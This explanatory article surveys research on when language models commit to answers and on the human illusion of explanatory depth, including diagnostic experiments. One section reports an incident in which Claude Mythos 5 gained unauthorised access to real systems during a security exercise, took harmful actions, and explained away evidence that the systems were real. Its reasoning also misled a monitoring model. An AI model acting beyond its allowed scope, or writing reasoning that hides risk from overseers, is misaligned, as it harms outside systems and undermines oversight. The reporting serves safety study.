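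| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers altered before the commitment point | Answer unchanged, numbers altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison probably understates the importance of the later text. When the researchers altered the later numbers, the model still had an intact derivation to rely on. When they altered the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the commitment point, so no later check could correct the errors. Altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the model was not ignoring the later text.

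An early commitment point is not necessarily premature. A student who solves a problem in three lines and spends another three checking it also commits halfway through. Scalena and colleagues kept only problems that the model got wrong without reasoning, so the text before the commitment point contributed to the answer. In many cases the model gave at least one other answer with some confidence before it reached its final one.

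These problems also contained all their information from the start, so the experiment can't show whether a model that has settled on an answer would revise it if later evidence contradicted it.

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided forcing answers by calculating the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" verdicts after every token. Asked whether four numbers add up to an even number, Qwen3-4B settled about 17 tokens before its verdict appeared, roughly 26 tokens into the response, and was always right. Asked which of two sums was larger, it settled after only about 5 tokens and was right 84% of the time. When it was wrong, it had usually settled on the wrong answer before stating it.

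### Decisions that show before any reasoning

Some decisions can be detected even earlier. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a software tool. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the decision from the model's activations (the numbers its network computes as it processes text), taken before the model had written any reasoning. Given one case where the model went on to use a tool and one where it did not, the probes ranked the pair correctly more than 90% of the time for both models on both benchmarks.

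The probes may only show that the request made the decision obvious. Anyone could predict, before a doctor has thought about a suspected broken arm, that the doctor will X-ray it. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore pushed the activations towards or away from using a tool. This reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, while pushing the activations in an unrelated direction reversed none.

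The model's reasoning often justified the new decision instead of arguing against it. In one case, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it justified setting the volume to 100 instead. But the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its reasoning, so the experiment does not prove that the decision was final before the reasoning began.

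Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Only driving gets the car washed, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, and letting it reason at length barely helped. In five of six correct runs that Jo examined, a tool for interpreting activations still indicated "walk" just before the model recommended driving. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that reasoning can sometimes overcome an early wrong answer.

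*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026), however, reports that tests during generation on mathematics problems found early commitment in fewer than 5% of cases, which suggests that the answer to such problems usually builds up step by step.

Garcia also shows how tests that alter a chain of thought can mislead. A small Qwen model read finished solutions to school mathematics problems in which the last third contained errors. The errors cut accuracy by 76 points when the solution ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. The experiment with altered numbers by Scalena and colleagues may have the same problem, because the text up to the commitment point may already state the answer.

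Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. A model can recognise immediately that a request calls for a tool, or that people usually walk short distances, but it has to work through the steps of an unfamiliar calculation to reach an answer. Diagnosis often resembles recognition more than calculation, so models may commit early more often there, but none of these experiments tested that.

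### When the early answer is wrong

Settling early on a correct answer does no harm beyond the computation used to generate the rest of the text. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, measured how many errors involve early commitment in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They took questions the model had answered wrongly from five multiple-choice collections and scored every option before the reasoning began and after each quarter of it. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option had the highest score by the midpoint and kept it until the end.

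By this measure, about two thirds of the errors did not involve early commitment. Like the review by Graber and colleagues, the figure is limited because it covers only errors. If the model settles just as early on most of its right answers, early commitment does not help identify the wrong ones.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the image still supported the right answer by replacing it with a blank, blurred or unrelated picture and leaving the reasoning unchanged. By the end of the reasoning, the original image raised the right option's score by 0.074 more than the replacements did, and the wrong option's by only 0.015 more, yet the wrong option remained ahead. The image was still affecting the model, but the written reasoning outweighed it.

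Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found a similar gap between judging a text and resisting its influence. Their models could usually tell that a line of reasoning was irrelevant to a question when they saw it on its own. But when the researchers inserted the same reasoning into the models' own chain of thought, the models tended to continue it, and their accuracy fell sharply.

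### A model that explained the evidence away

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The most serious involved Claude Mythos 5. It was told to attack a fictional company and that it had no internet access. But a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, where it took harmful actions while still describing its surroundings as a simulation in its chain of thought.

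Mythos 5 did sometimes notice contrary evidence. It once wrote that something it had encountered "smells like the REAL internet", and one step later that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and carried on.

Anthropic showed each observation from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the observations to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had described the observation that way in about 1% of its actions. It attributed the observation to the simulation in 72% and did not address whether the system was real in 27%.

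The copies resemble the control group in the physician experiments, because they judged each item without a leading answer to defend. But the gap between 79% and 1% does not measure distortion alone, because Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, whereas the model in the exercise only volunteered remarks. The copies also had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction gave the model in the exercise good reason to expect a simulation, as did its training, in which many websites had been simulated.

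The instruction justified some doubt about each observation, but repeated evidence should have reduced that doubt. Suppose the instruction made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each observation was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent observations would bring the odds back to about even, and another ten would make the real internet about 1,000 times as likely. The observations were not fully independent, since a designer who could fake one website convincingly could probably fake others. A careful reasoner would therefore have looked for a test that could distinguish a simulation from the real internet. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 never tested the question systematically.

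Another model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, did run such tests during its own incident. It labelled 31% of what it found as signs of the real internet, while separate copies labelled 66% that way. It decided it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. This comparison is fairer because the model was explicitly trying to work out whether the internet was real.

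Mythos 5's stated beliefs also changed during its run. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it chose its harmful plan, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers. Within about 200 actions that figure fell to around 15%, although the evidence had only grown. The figure later dropped to almost zero, then returned to about 40% after the software summarized the record a second time. The answers evidently depended on the record's wording as well as on what had happened.

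In another set of replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 55%, 45% and 40% when one, two or three turns of its own activity followed. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The reminder contained no information about whether the systems were real, so these replays measure persistence in a course of action rather than misreading of evidence.

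The written reasoning also misled a second model. Anthropic tested a monitoring system in which another Claude model reads the record and flags dangerous behaviour. That model flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. A fresh reviewer may therefore judge better without seeing the reasoning.

Anthropic found no single cause. It trained another version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Rewarding models for finishing tasks may therefore contribute to the problem, as rewarding right answers contributes to guessing. The later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored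 below 2.

### Mistaken or insincere

Mythos 5 may have correctly read the evidence that the systems were real, but written that they were simulated because that allowed it to continue. Anthropic took the written reasoning at face value in its first report, in July. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed.

Some of the model's answers look insincere. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. The promise of privacy may have led the model to reveal doubts it had concealed, or it may have suggested that the questioner expected doubts. Anthropic found that the wording of its questions also affected the answers in other ways.

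Mythos 5 also contradicted itself. It once put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%. When Anthropic challenged the model's admissions that a target might be real, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. The two estimates cannot both be honest reports of one stable belief, but the model may have had no stable belief and generated whatever best fit the latest question.

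Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into sentences to look for beliefs the model had not written down. The model called its surroundings simulated 234 times, and in 44 of those cases (19%) the tool's output suggested the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this evidence weak, and the tool's output is sometimes fabricated. A model arguing against a possibility may also represent it internally without accepting it.

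In the most informative replays, Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from following its original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

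If the model had taken the harmful actions only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made them less common. It apparently continued unless it was certain it was doing harm, which is reckless whether or not it meant what it wrote. The replays can't show what it believed during the original run. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and most of the results rely on other language models to classify its answers. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

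In a further experiment, researchers could locate the source of the error by giving fresh copies of Mythos 5 the original instructions and all the observations, but none of its earlier reasoning. If the copies still concluded that they were in a simulation, the instructions would explain much of the mistake. If they recognised the real internet, the earlier reasoning would be the more likely cause. The researchers could also tell half of the copies only to judge the evidence and the other half to finish the exercise. If only the second group called the internet simulated, the task would be biasing the answer, though the experiment could not show whether those copies believed it.

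## The illusion of explanatory depth

Mythos 5 gave fluent but wrong explanations for most of the signs that it had reached the real internet. People tend to take a fluent explanation as evidence of understanding, and they can misjudge their own understanding even before they try to explain anything. Someone who uses a zipper every day may feel sure they know how it works, then struggle to describe how the slider joins the two rows of teeth. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that you understand how something works in more detail than you can explain. It is a form of overestimation that concerns a mechanism rather than a test score.

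### Rating, explaining and rating again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University named the illusion in 2002 and devised the standard test for it. Participants first learn to rate their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* reports that the training uses a crossbow as its example and shows participants what an explanation worth a 1, a 4 or a 7 looks like. They should therefore know from the start that a 7 requires a detailed account.

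Participants then rate their understanding of a long list of items, such as a can opener and a zipper (48 items in the version that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes). Next they write a step-by-step causal explanation of a few items, four in that version, and rate their understanding of those items again. They then answer a diagnostic question that requires knowledge of the mechanism. For example, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, asked how pulling the handle of a hand-operated air pump makes air enter the chamber. Participants then rate their understanding a third time. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rate how well they had understood the device before reading it and how well they understand it now.

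People rate their understanding of a device, such as a zipper, lower after trying to explain how it works, and researchers measure the illusion by the size of the drop. Participants receive no new information about the device between the two ratings, so Rozenblit and Keil inferred that the first rating was inflated.

General overconfidence would also produce a fall in ratings, so Rozenblit and Keil ran the same experiment on facts such as national capitals, film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta or making an international phone call. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, ratings did not fall for procedures, and they fell much less for facts and stories than for devices. Warning participants that they would be tested reduced the fall for devices but did not remove it, according to a passage quoted in Skeptophilia's *the illusion of understanding* (2015).

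The illusion of explanatory depth replicates reliably. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. A feeling of power, which they had expected to strengthen the illusion, had only a small effect on it.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate their understanding of mechanisms in particular. Someone holding a zipper can see how the parts move, and may mistake what they see for something they remember. Knowing what the slider does can also feel like knowing how it works. An explanation has no obvious end, because every part has a mechanism of its own, so people can't easily tell how much of the explanation they know. And people rarely have to explain devices, whereas they often try to recall a name or retell a film and notice at once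 when they fail. Weather forecasters' good calibration is usually explained in a similar way, since they keep finding out whether they were right.

### What the first rating measures

"How well do you understand a zipper?" can mean more than one thing. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. That person wants to know which buttons to press, not how radio waves work. If participants in the experiments first rate how well they know what a zipper is for, and later rate how well they know its parts, the two ratings measure different things.

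Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested whether the wording of the rating question affects the illusion. They had 83 students rate their understanding of 15 objects and then explain a zipper and an air pump. In half of the conditions, students rated how well they understood each object, following Rozenblit and Keil's original wording. In the others, they rated from the start how deeply they understood its physical and mechanical workings. With the more specific wording, ratings fell by about 0.6 standard deviations less. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz report that it eliminated the illusion for the air pump and reduced it for the zipper.

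Their pooled analysis of both objects counts most students twice, which makes the result look more certain than it is. But the difference was statistically significant for each object separately. Much of the fall in the original experiments may therefore come from a vague question, even though participants had just seen the crossbow explanations.

The illusion can cause harm even when the question is vague, because people may not notice which question they are answering. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* compares the error to attribute substitution, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one without realising it. A patient who knows what a drug is for may feel well informed about how it works and decide about treatment on that basis.

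Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also tried to help some students write better explanations by first having them list similar objects and describe how each was like and unlike the object they would explain. The exercise was supposed to keep ratings from falling by bringing the mechanism to mind. Instead, ratings fell more, especially for the zipper, and the explanations remained shallow. Thinking harder about a device's structure evidently did not give students the knowledge they lacked.

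Another account holds that people confuse their own knowledge with everyone else's. Nearly everyone knows that humans need oxygen, but few can explain why, and those who can't may still feel that they know. Wilson describes an experiment in which Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about made-up phenomena. People rated their own understanding higher when they were told that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easy to obtain. They could not have known anything about these phenomena, so the higher ratings must have come from believing that someone else did.

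### Doubting what one has not explained

In 2023 Ethan Meyers and colleagues tested whether trying to explain one item changes how well people think they understand unrelated ones. They had people explain one item and then rate their understanding of that item and five others again. Ratings fell for the others too. The most natural reading of Rozenblit and Keil's experiment is that people who try to explain a zipper lower their rating because they discover particular gaps in what they know about zippers. Discovering those gaps would not explain lower ratings for unrelated items.

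In two of the experiments, a control group only copied out an explanation that the researchers supplied. Wilson reports that this group's ratings also fell, though by less than those of people who wrote their own, so part of the fall did not require composing an explanation.

Wilson objects that the design had participants give all their second ratings on one page, which invited them to compare the explained item with the rest and adjust the numbers to match. In her own experiment, people explained six devices and rated those six again, along with six they had not explained. She expected ratings of the unexplained devices to fall less than ratings of the explained ones, but they fell more.

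If ratings fall by 1.0 point for explained devices and by 0.7 for unexplained ones, only the 0.3-point difference can reflect gaps people discovered in their knowledge of a particular device, because the rest of the fall occurs even when they don't try to explain it. In Wilson's experiment, ratings fell less for explained devices than for unexplained ones, so this difference is negative. Writing an explanation may also remind people of what they do know, which would offset part of a general loss of confidence for the explained devices.

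Explaining a zipper might lower people's ratings of how well they understand a different device by teaching them what the researchers mean by a 7. It might also teach them that they understand devices less well than they thought. That would be a reasonable inference, since someone who has just failed to explain six familiar devices has good reason to doubt that they can explain a seventh. If this second explanation is right, people do discover specific gaps in their understanding, and then generalise from them.

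The evidence is mixed on whether people lower their ratings in response to what they have written. Wilson cites earlier work from her laboratory in which the apparent completeness of an explanation, and the number of causal links in it, predicted how far the rating fell. But in the new experiment, the quality of people's explanations did not predict how much they lowered their ratings for other devices.

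Wilson also mentions regression to the mean as a rival explanation. Any rating contains some random error, so a less extreme rating tends to follow an unusually high or low one. If researchers choose the devices in advance, the rises and falls should roughly cancel and leave the average unchanged. Regression could lower the average if researchers picked the devices that participants had rated highest, but it would not explain why the wording of the question matters.

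People do not fully retain what they learn from explaining. When Wilson brought participants back after a week, they still showed at least part of the illusion, both for devices they had explained and for new ones. Explaining then lowered their ratings of their own understanding more than it had the first time.

A fall in someone's rating therefore does not measure how much they found missing from their understanding of that device. The lower rating may be more accurate, but the experiments would have to compare each rating with an independent grade of the explanation to establish that.

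### Graduates, voters and the limits of the effect

Experts can explain more than other people, but they may also overestimate how much they can explain. In 2016 Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they could explain various topics, then to rate themselves again after trying. People with more education judged themselves accurately on everyday topics but overrated themselves on topics from the subject they had studied at university. Fisher and Keil's explanation is that graduates remember once understanding the material but do not notice how much of the detail they have forgotten.

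Fisher and Keil's result may apply better to the parts of medicine that a doctor studied once and seldom uses than to those the doctor practises. A cardiologist who explains heart failure to patients every week has regular chances to notice a gap in that explanation. The doctors who treated vasculitis with steroids, for example, presumably knew that steroids relieve many conditions, but no one had asked them to explain why the patient's improvement pointed to vasculitis in particular.

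Philip Fernbach and colleagues proposed in 2013 that people hold extreme political views partly because they think they understand policies better than they do. In their abstract, which Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, they report that explaining in detail how a policy would work led people to rate their understanding lower and moderate their views. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing the policy did neither. Similarly, Koriat and colleagues found that writing a reason for one's answer to a general-knowledge question hardly changed confidence.

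Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio tried to repeat the political result in three preregistered replications, published in 2021. People again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their views did not become more moderate, which was the effect that had made the result interesting outside the laboratory. Someone can admit they don't know how a carbon tax works and still be sure they want one, perhaps because their preference never depended on how the tax works.

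### Confidence before and after a model explains

Researchers could apply the idea to a language model in at least three ways. They could check whether its confidence falls after it explains a mechanism, whether it can use a concept that it defines correctly, or whether the method it describes matches the computation that produced its answer. Only the first test follows Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, because the other two do not ask the model to judge its own understanding.

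In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) carried out part of that procedure with six models. Each model read three short answers that students had handwritten to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" It had to match them to a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and state its confidence in each match. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old had written the most casual one, which mentioned season tickets for ice hockey. In three of the six conditions, Lee then told the model who had written each answer and asked it to explain what had led to its choices.

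The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the condition in which models received no information about where the texts came from. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. The last column also covers two other conditions, and counts the explanations that contained a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping".

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
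| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model, but also the least accurate and the most confident. In the passages Lee read, it criticised its own reasoning, for instance by admitting that it had treated enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. Lee concludes that a model's skill at diagnosing its errors does not indicate how good its judgement is.

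That conclusion rests mainly on one model. GPT-4o was about as inaccurate and as confident as DeepSeek V4, yet it hardly ever mentioned stereotypes. The more accurate models also had fewer mistakes to explain. Claude Fable 5, for example, matched all three texts correctly in 33 of the 36 sessions behind its accuracy figure. The table is better evidence of differences in how models talk about errors than of a link between self-criticism and poor judgement.

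Lee chose texts that run against the usual pattern. If teenagers generally write more casually than adults, a judge who relied on that fact would be reasoning sensibly but would still do badly here, much as Norman argued about misleading details in medical cases. No people took the test for comparison, and three texts are too few to show how often models misjudge writers in general.

The main limitation of Lee's study as a test of the illusion of explanatory depth is that Lee did not ask the models to rate their confidence again after the explanation. A lower second rating would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the model had just learned the right answers. Each session also started afresh, so the models could not apply what they had written about their errors. Lee suggests presenting the texts again in a new order within the same conversation, but new texts by other writers would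 be better because a model could remember who wrote the old ones.

In a proper test on models, some copies of a model would immediately rate how well they can explain a device, without any chain of thought, because they might otherwise work through the mechanism first. Other copies could rate themselves only after explaining the device, so they would have no earlier rating to stay consistent with. Further copies could first explain an unrelated device or copy out an explanation, as in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues.

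Researchers would need to test the model on some devices that it explains well and others that it explains badly, with experts grading the explanations. Training text contains many explanations of zippers, for example, and a model that explains a zipper perfectly has no reason to lower its rating of its own understanding. If the rating falls only after bad explanations, the model can detect its own gaps. If it falls equally after good and bad ones, explaining merely makes the model more cautious.

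A model's rating of its own understanding might also rise after it explains a device. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer as more likely to be right when it is presented as their own, and here the model would have its own explanation in front of it. People in the standard experiment become less sure when they see what they have written, so a rise would clearly distinguish models from people.

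### Correct definitions and failed use

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines models that define a concept correctly and then fail to use it. In one example, GPT-4o explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme makes alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

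Mancoridis and colleagues start from why exams work for people. They represent a way of understanding a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and call the correct function *f\**. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a few questions so that anyone with a human misunderstanding will get at least one wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call a smallest such set a keystone. Any person whose *f* agrees with *f\** on the keystone must have *f = f\**.

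The guarantee covers only the functions that people have. A language model might have a different function that agrees with *f\** on every keystone question but disagrees elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. A model with potemkin understanding could pass an exam that a person could pass only by understanding the subject.

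To look for it, they used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined 94.2% of them correctly. The models then had to decide whether examples fitted a concept, produce their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit.

| Failure rate after a correct definition | Recognising examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
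|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 66% | 62% | 52% |

The failure rates for recognising examples are twice the share of questions that the models got wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that guessing, which would get half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 100%. A failure rate of 55% therefore means that the models answered about 27% of the questions incorrectly. The rates for producing and editing examples don't need to be halved in this way.

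All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The failure rates are therefore out of date, and only rerunning the benchmark on current models could show how much of the gap remains. DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the seven trained to reason at length, and it did worse than average at editing, so reasoning did not obviously solve the problem at the time.

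Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a question that people answer correctly only if they can use the concept. Asking for a definition may not be a keystone for people, since a student may know that a Shakespearean sonnet needs iambic pentameter and still write a line that doesn't scan. Some of the models' failures may likewise show a lack of skill rather than a strange understanding. A model that processes text as tokens, for example, has no direct access to syllables. GPT-4o's failed rhyme is more telling, because the model could detect the fault in its own output.

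Unlike Rozenblit and Keil's participants, who could use a zipper but not explain how it works, these models could explain a rhyme scheme but not reliably use it. The experiment also did not measure the models' confidence in their own understanding. The illusion is the examiner's, who hears a correct definition and assumes the model can apply it, as would usually be safe with a person.

### Explanations that do not match the computation

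In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found another kind of gap when they compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, without writing out any working, with how it explained the answer. One part of the network estimated the sum's rough size, and another computed that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1.

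The model's explanation of how to add was correct, and was wrong only as a description of what the network had done. The model had probably learned it from the many written descriptions of addition in its training text. A participant who gives a confused explanation of a zipper, by contrast, gets the mechanism itself wrong. That participant should become less confident, but the model's explanation gave no reason to lower its confidence that it understood addition.

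Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, comes closer to the human case by comparing models' explanations with events outside the network. One task was to improve the performance of a compiler, which translates program code into machine instructions. The other was to choose the settings that control how a machine-learning system trains. He counted an explanation as grounded if the cause it named matched the measured changes.

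Successful actions were 31 percentage points more common than grounded explanations in the compiler task, but 30 points less common in the other task. The explanations were coherent in both, so a reader could not have told from the writing alone whether the model was acting well for the wrong reasons or had found the problem but could not fix it. The 61-point difference between the tasks was statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval is wide (33 to 91 points), and two tasks can't show how general the pattern is.

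Chacón Sartori attributes the difference to how much the model could observe. He defines an observability gap as 1 − *I(O; C)/H(C)*, where *H(C)* is the uncertainty about the true causes before any observation and *I(O; C)* is how much of it the observations remove. Suppose a program could be slow for any of four equally likely reasons, which is two bits of uncertainty. A measurement that narrows the reasons to two removes one bit, so the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Even a perfect reasoner would then name the right cause only half the time.

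Wrong explanations of a compiler's behaviour may therefore be weak evidence about a model's ability to reason, because most of the information needed for a correct explanation was missing. A confident explanation would count against the model if the measurements were consistent with several explanations. That error would be closer to premature closure than to the illusion of explanatory depth, because another measurement could show which explanation is right.

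### People who read the explanations

A model's explanation can also affect how well readers think they understand something. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to search engines and AI answers strengthens the illusion, because people count what they can look up as knowledge they already have. They may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. This extends Sloman and Rabb's finding that people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher after merely hearing that scientists understood it.

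Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer a related follow-up question. The volunteers made their predictions first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. With the explanation, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

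Over 700 predictions, that improvement is about 14 more correct ones, which could easily be chance. It also varied with the kind of follow-up. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the researchers had added supporting facts to the question, and fell from 56% to 54% on questions written by GPT-3.5. Some explanations helped because they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up, while others were persuasive but irrelevant. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

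The volunteers judged how predictable GPT-4 was, not whether its answers were true, so the result does not show that explanations make people trust wrong answers. They also saw the same question again when they made their second prediction, which may have raised their confidence by itself. Comparing them with a group that made both predictions without seeing an explanation would show how much of the rise the explanations caused.

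## Whether more thinking time makes people more accurate

Trying to explain how a zipper works makes people less sure that they understand it, but it doesn't give them the knowledge they lack. Extra thinking time may not either. Yet doctors are often advised to slow down to make fewer diagnostic errors, on the theory that hasty intuition causes most of them.

Psychologists call conscious thinking that continues after a first answer is available "deliberation." Some have tested its value by timing people and checking whether their slower answers are more accurate. Others have told people to slow down or asked them to reconsider their answers, and a few have hurried people to see how much accuracy they lose. The results differ, partly because these methods test different things.

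### Slow answers are more often wrong

In *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy* (2012), Sherbino, Dore and colleagues gave 25 written cases to 75 Canadian medical graduates who had just taken a national licensing exam. Faster diagnoses were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.54 between time and accuracy.

A correlation between longer thinking time and more diagnostic errors doesn't show that thinking makes doctors less accurate. Suppose a doctor sees 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones, and that spending more or less time on a case would never change the diagnosis. If the doctor spends longer on the hard cases and gets more of them wrong, longer thinking time will still be correlated with errors.

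| | Seconds per case | Share right | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy cases | 60 | 90% | 45 | 5 |
| 50 hard cases | 180 | 50% | 25 | 25 |

The 30 wrong answers took an average of 160 seconds and the 70 right ones 103 seconds, although thinking time had no effect on accuracy. The doctor was slower and less accurate on hard cases. The same figures could also occur if thinking longer helped a lot. If the doctor would have got only 30% of the hard cases right after one minute, the extra two minutes prevented ten errors, but the wrong answers would still have taken longer on average.

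Sherbino and colleagues partly dealt with this by examining each case separately. In 23 of the 25 cases, the graduates who answered faster were more accurate, and differences between cases can't explain that. The overall pattern also remained when they accounted for the graduates' exam scores. But a case that is easy for one doctor can be hard for another. In 19 of the 25 cases, graduates with more experience of the disease did better, and doctors are likely to recognise a disease faster if they have seen it before. If one row of the table represented graduates who had seen the disease and the other represented those who hadn't, the same 57-second gap would appear within a single case.

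In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal and colleagues gave eight cases to 117 internal medicine residents in the Netherlands and the United States, and compared each resident's correct diagnoses with the same resident's incorrect ones. The 113 residents in the main analysis took an average of 115 seconds over correct diagnoses and 129 over incorrect ones. This difference can't be explained by better doctors being faster, but it could be explained by harder cases taking longer and leading to more errors. The researchers adjusted the times for the length of each case but not for its difficulty, and the residents rated the cases they got wrong as more complex.

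Staal and colleagues reply that the residents judged their own performance poorly, so they are unlikely to have slowed down consistently on the cases they got wrong. But a hard case can take longer whether or not the doctor suspects a mistake. Their evidence of poor judgement also comes from comparing residents with one another. The more confident residents were hardly more accurate on average, but individual residents were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

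The experiment was also meant to test whether errors caused by bias are made quickly. Before diagnosing the eight cases, residents judged diagnoses supplied for six others, two of which resembled later cases with a different disease. This was meant to cause availability bias, in which a resident who had just read about pneumonia, for example, would think of it too readily when a similar patient appeared. The attempt failed, as seeing an earlier case did not make residents reliably more likely to give its diagnosis for the similar one.

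Residents who gave the planted diagnosis anyway took 115 seconds, the same as for correct diagnoses, while other errors took 136 seconds. Only 28 residents gave the planted diagnosis, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, comparing all right answers with all wrong ones would hide a few quick errors among many slow ones, and the quick errors are the ones that advice to slow down is meant to prevent.

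### Telling people to slow down

Researchers can control for case difficulty by giving two groups the same cases and changing only how long each group thinks. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, told 96 residents to diagnose 20 cases as quickly as they could without making mistakes, and told another 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent 89 seconds per case and got 45.0% right, while the quick group spent 69 seconds and got 44.5% right. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

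In both groups, wrong diagnoses took an average of 17 seconds longer than right ones. Slower answers were worse, but making people slow down barely changed their accuracy. We would expect this if difficulty explains most of the link between slowness and error.

Norman and colleagues tested the quick group in 2010 and the careful group in 2011 instead of assigning people at random, so a slightly weaker 2011 group could have hidden a benefit. Sandra Monteiro and colleagues later assigned 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians at random to fast or slow instructions, and again the slow group was no more accurate. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes this trial and another in which slowing down did not help trainees and faculty with cases written to induce bias. The second trial matters because it tested the kind of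 error that Staal and colleagues failed to produce.

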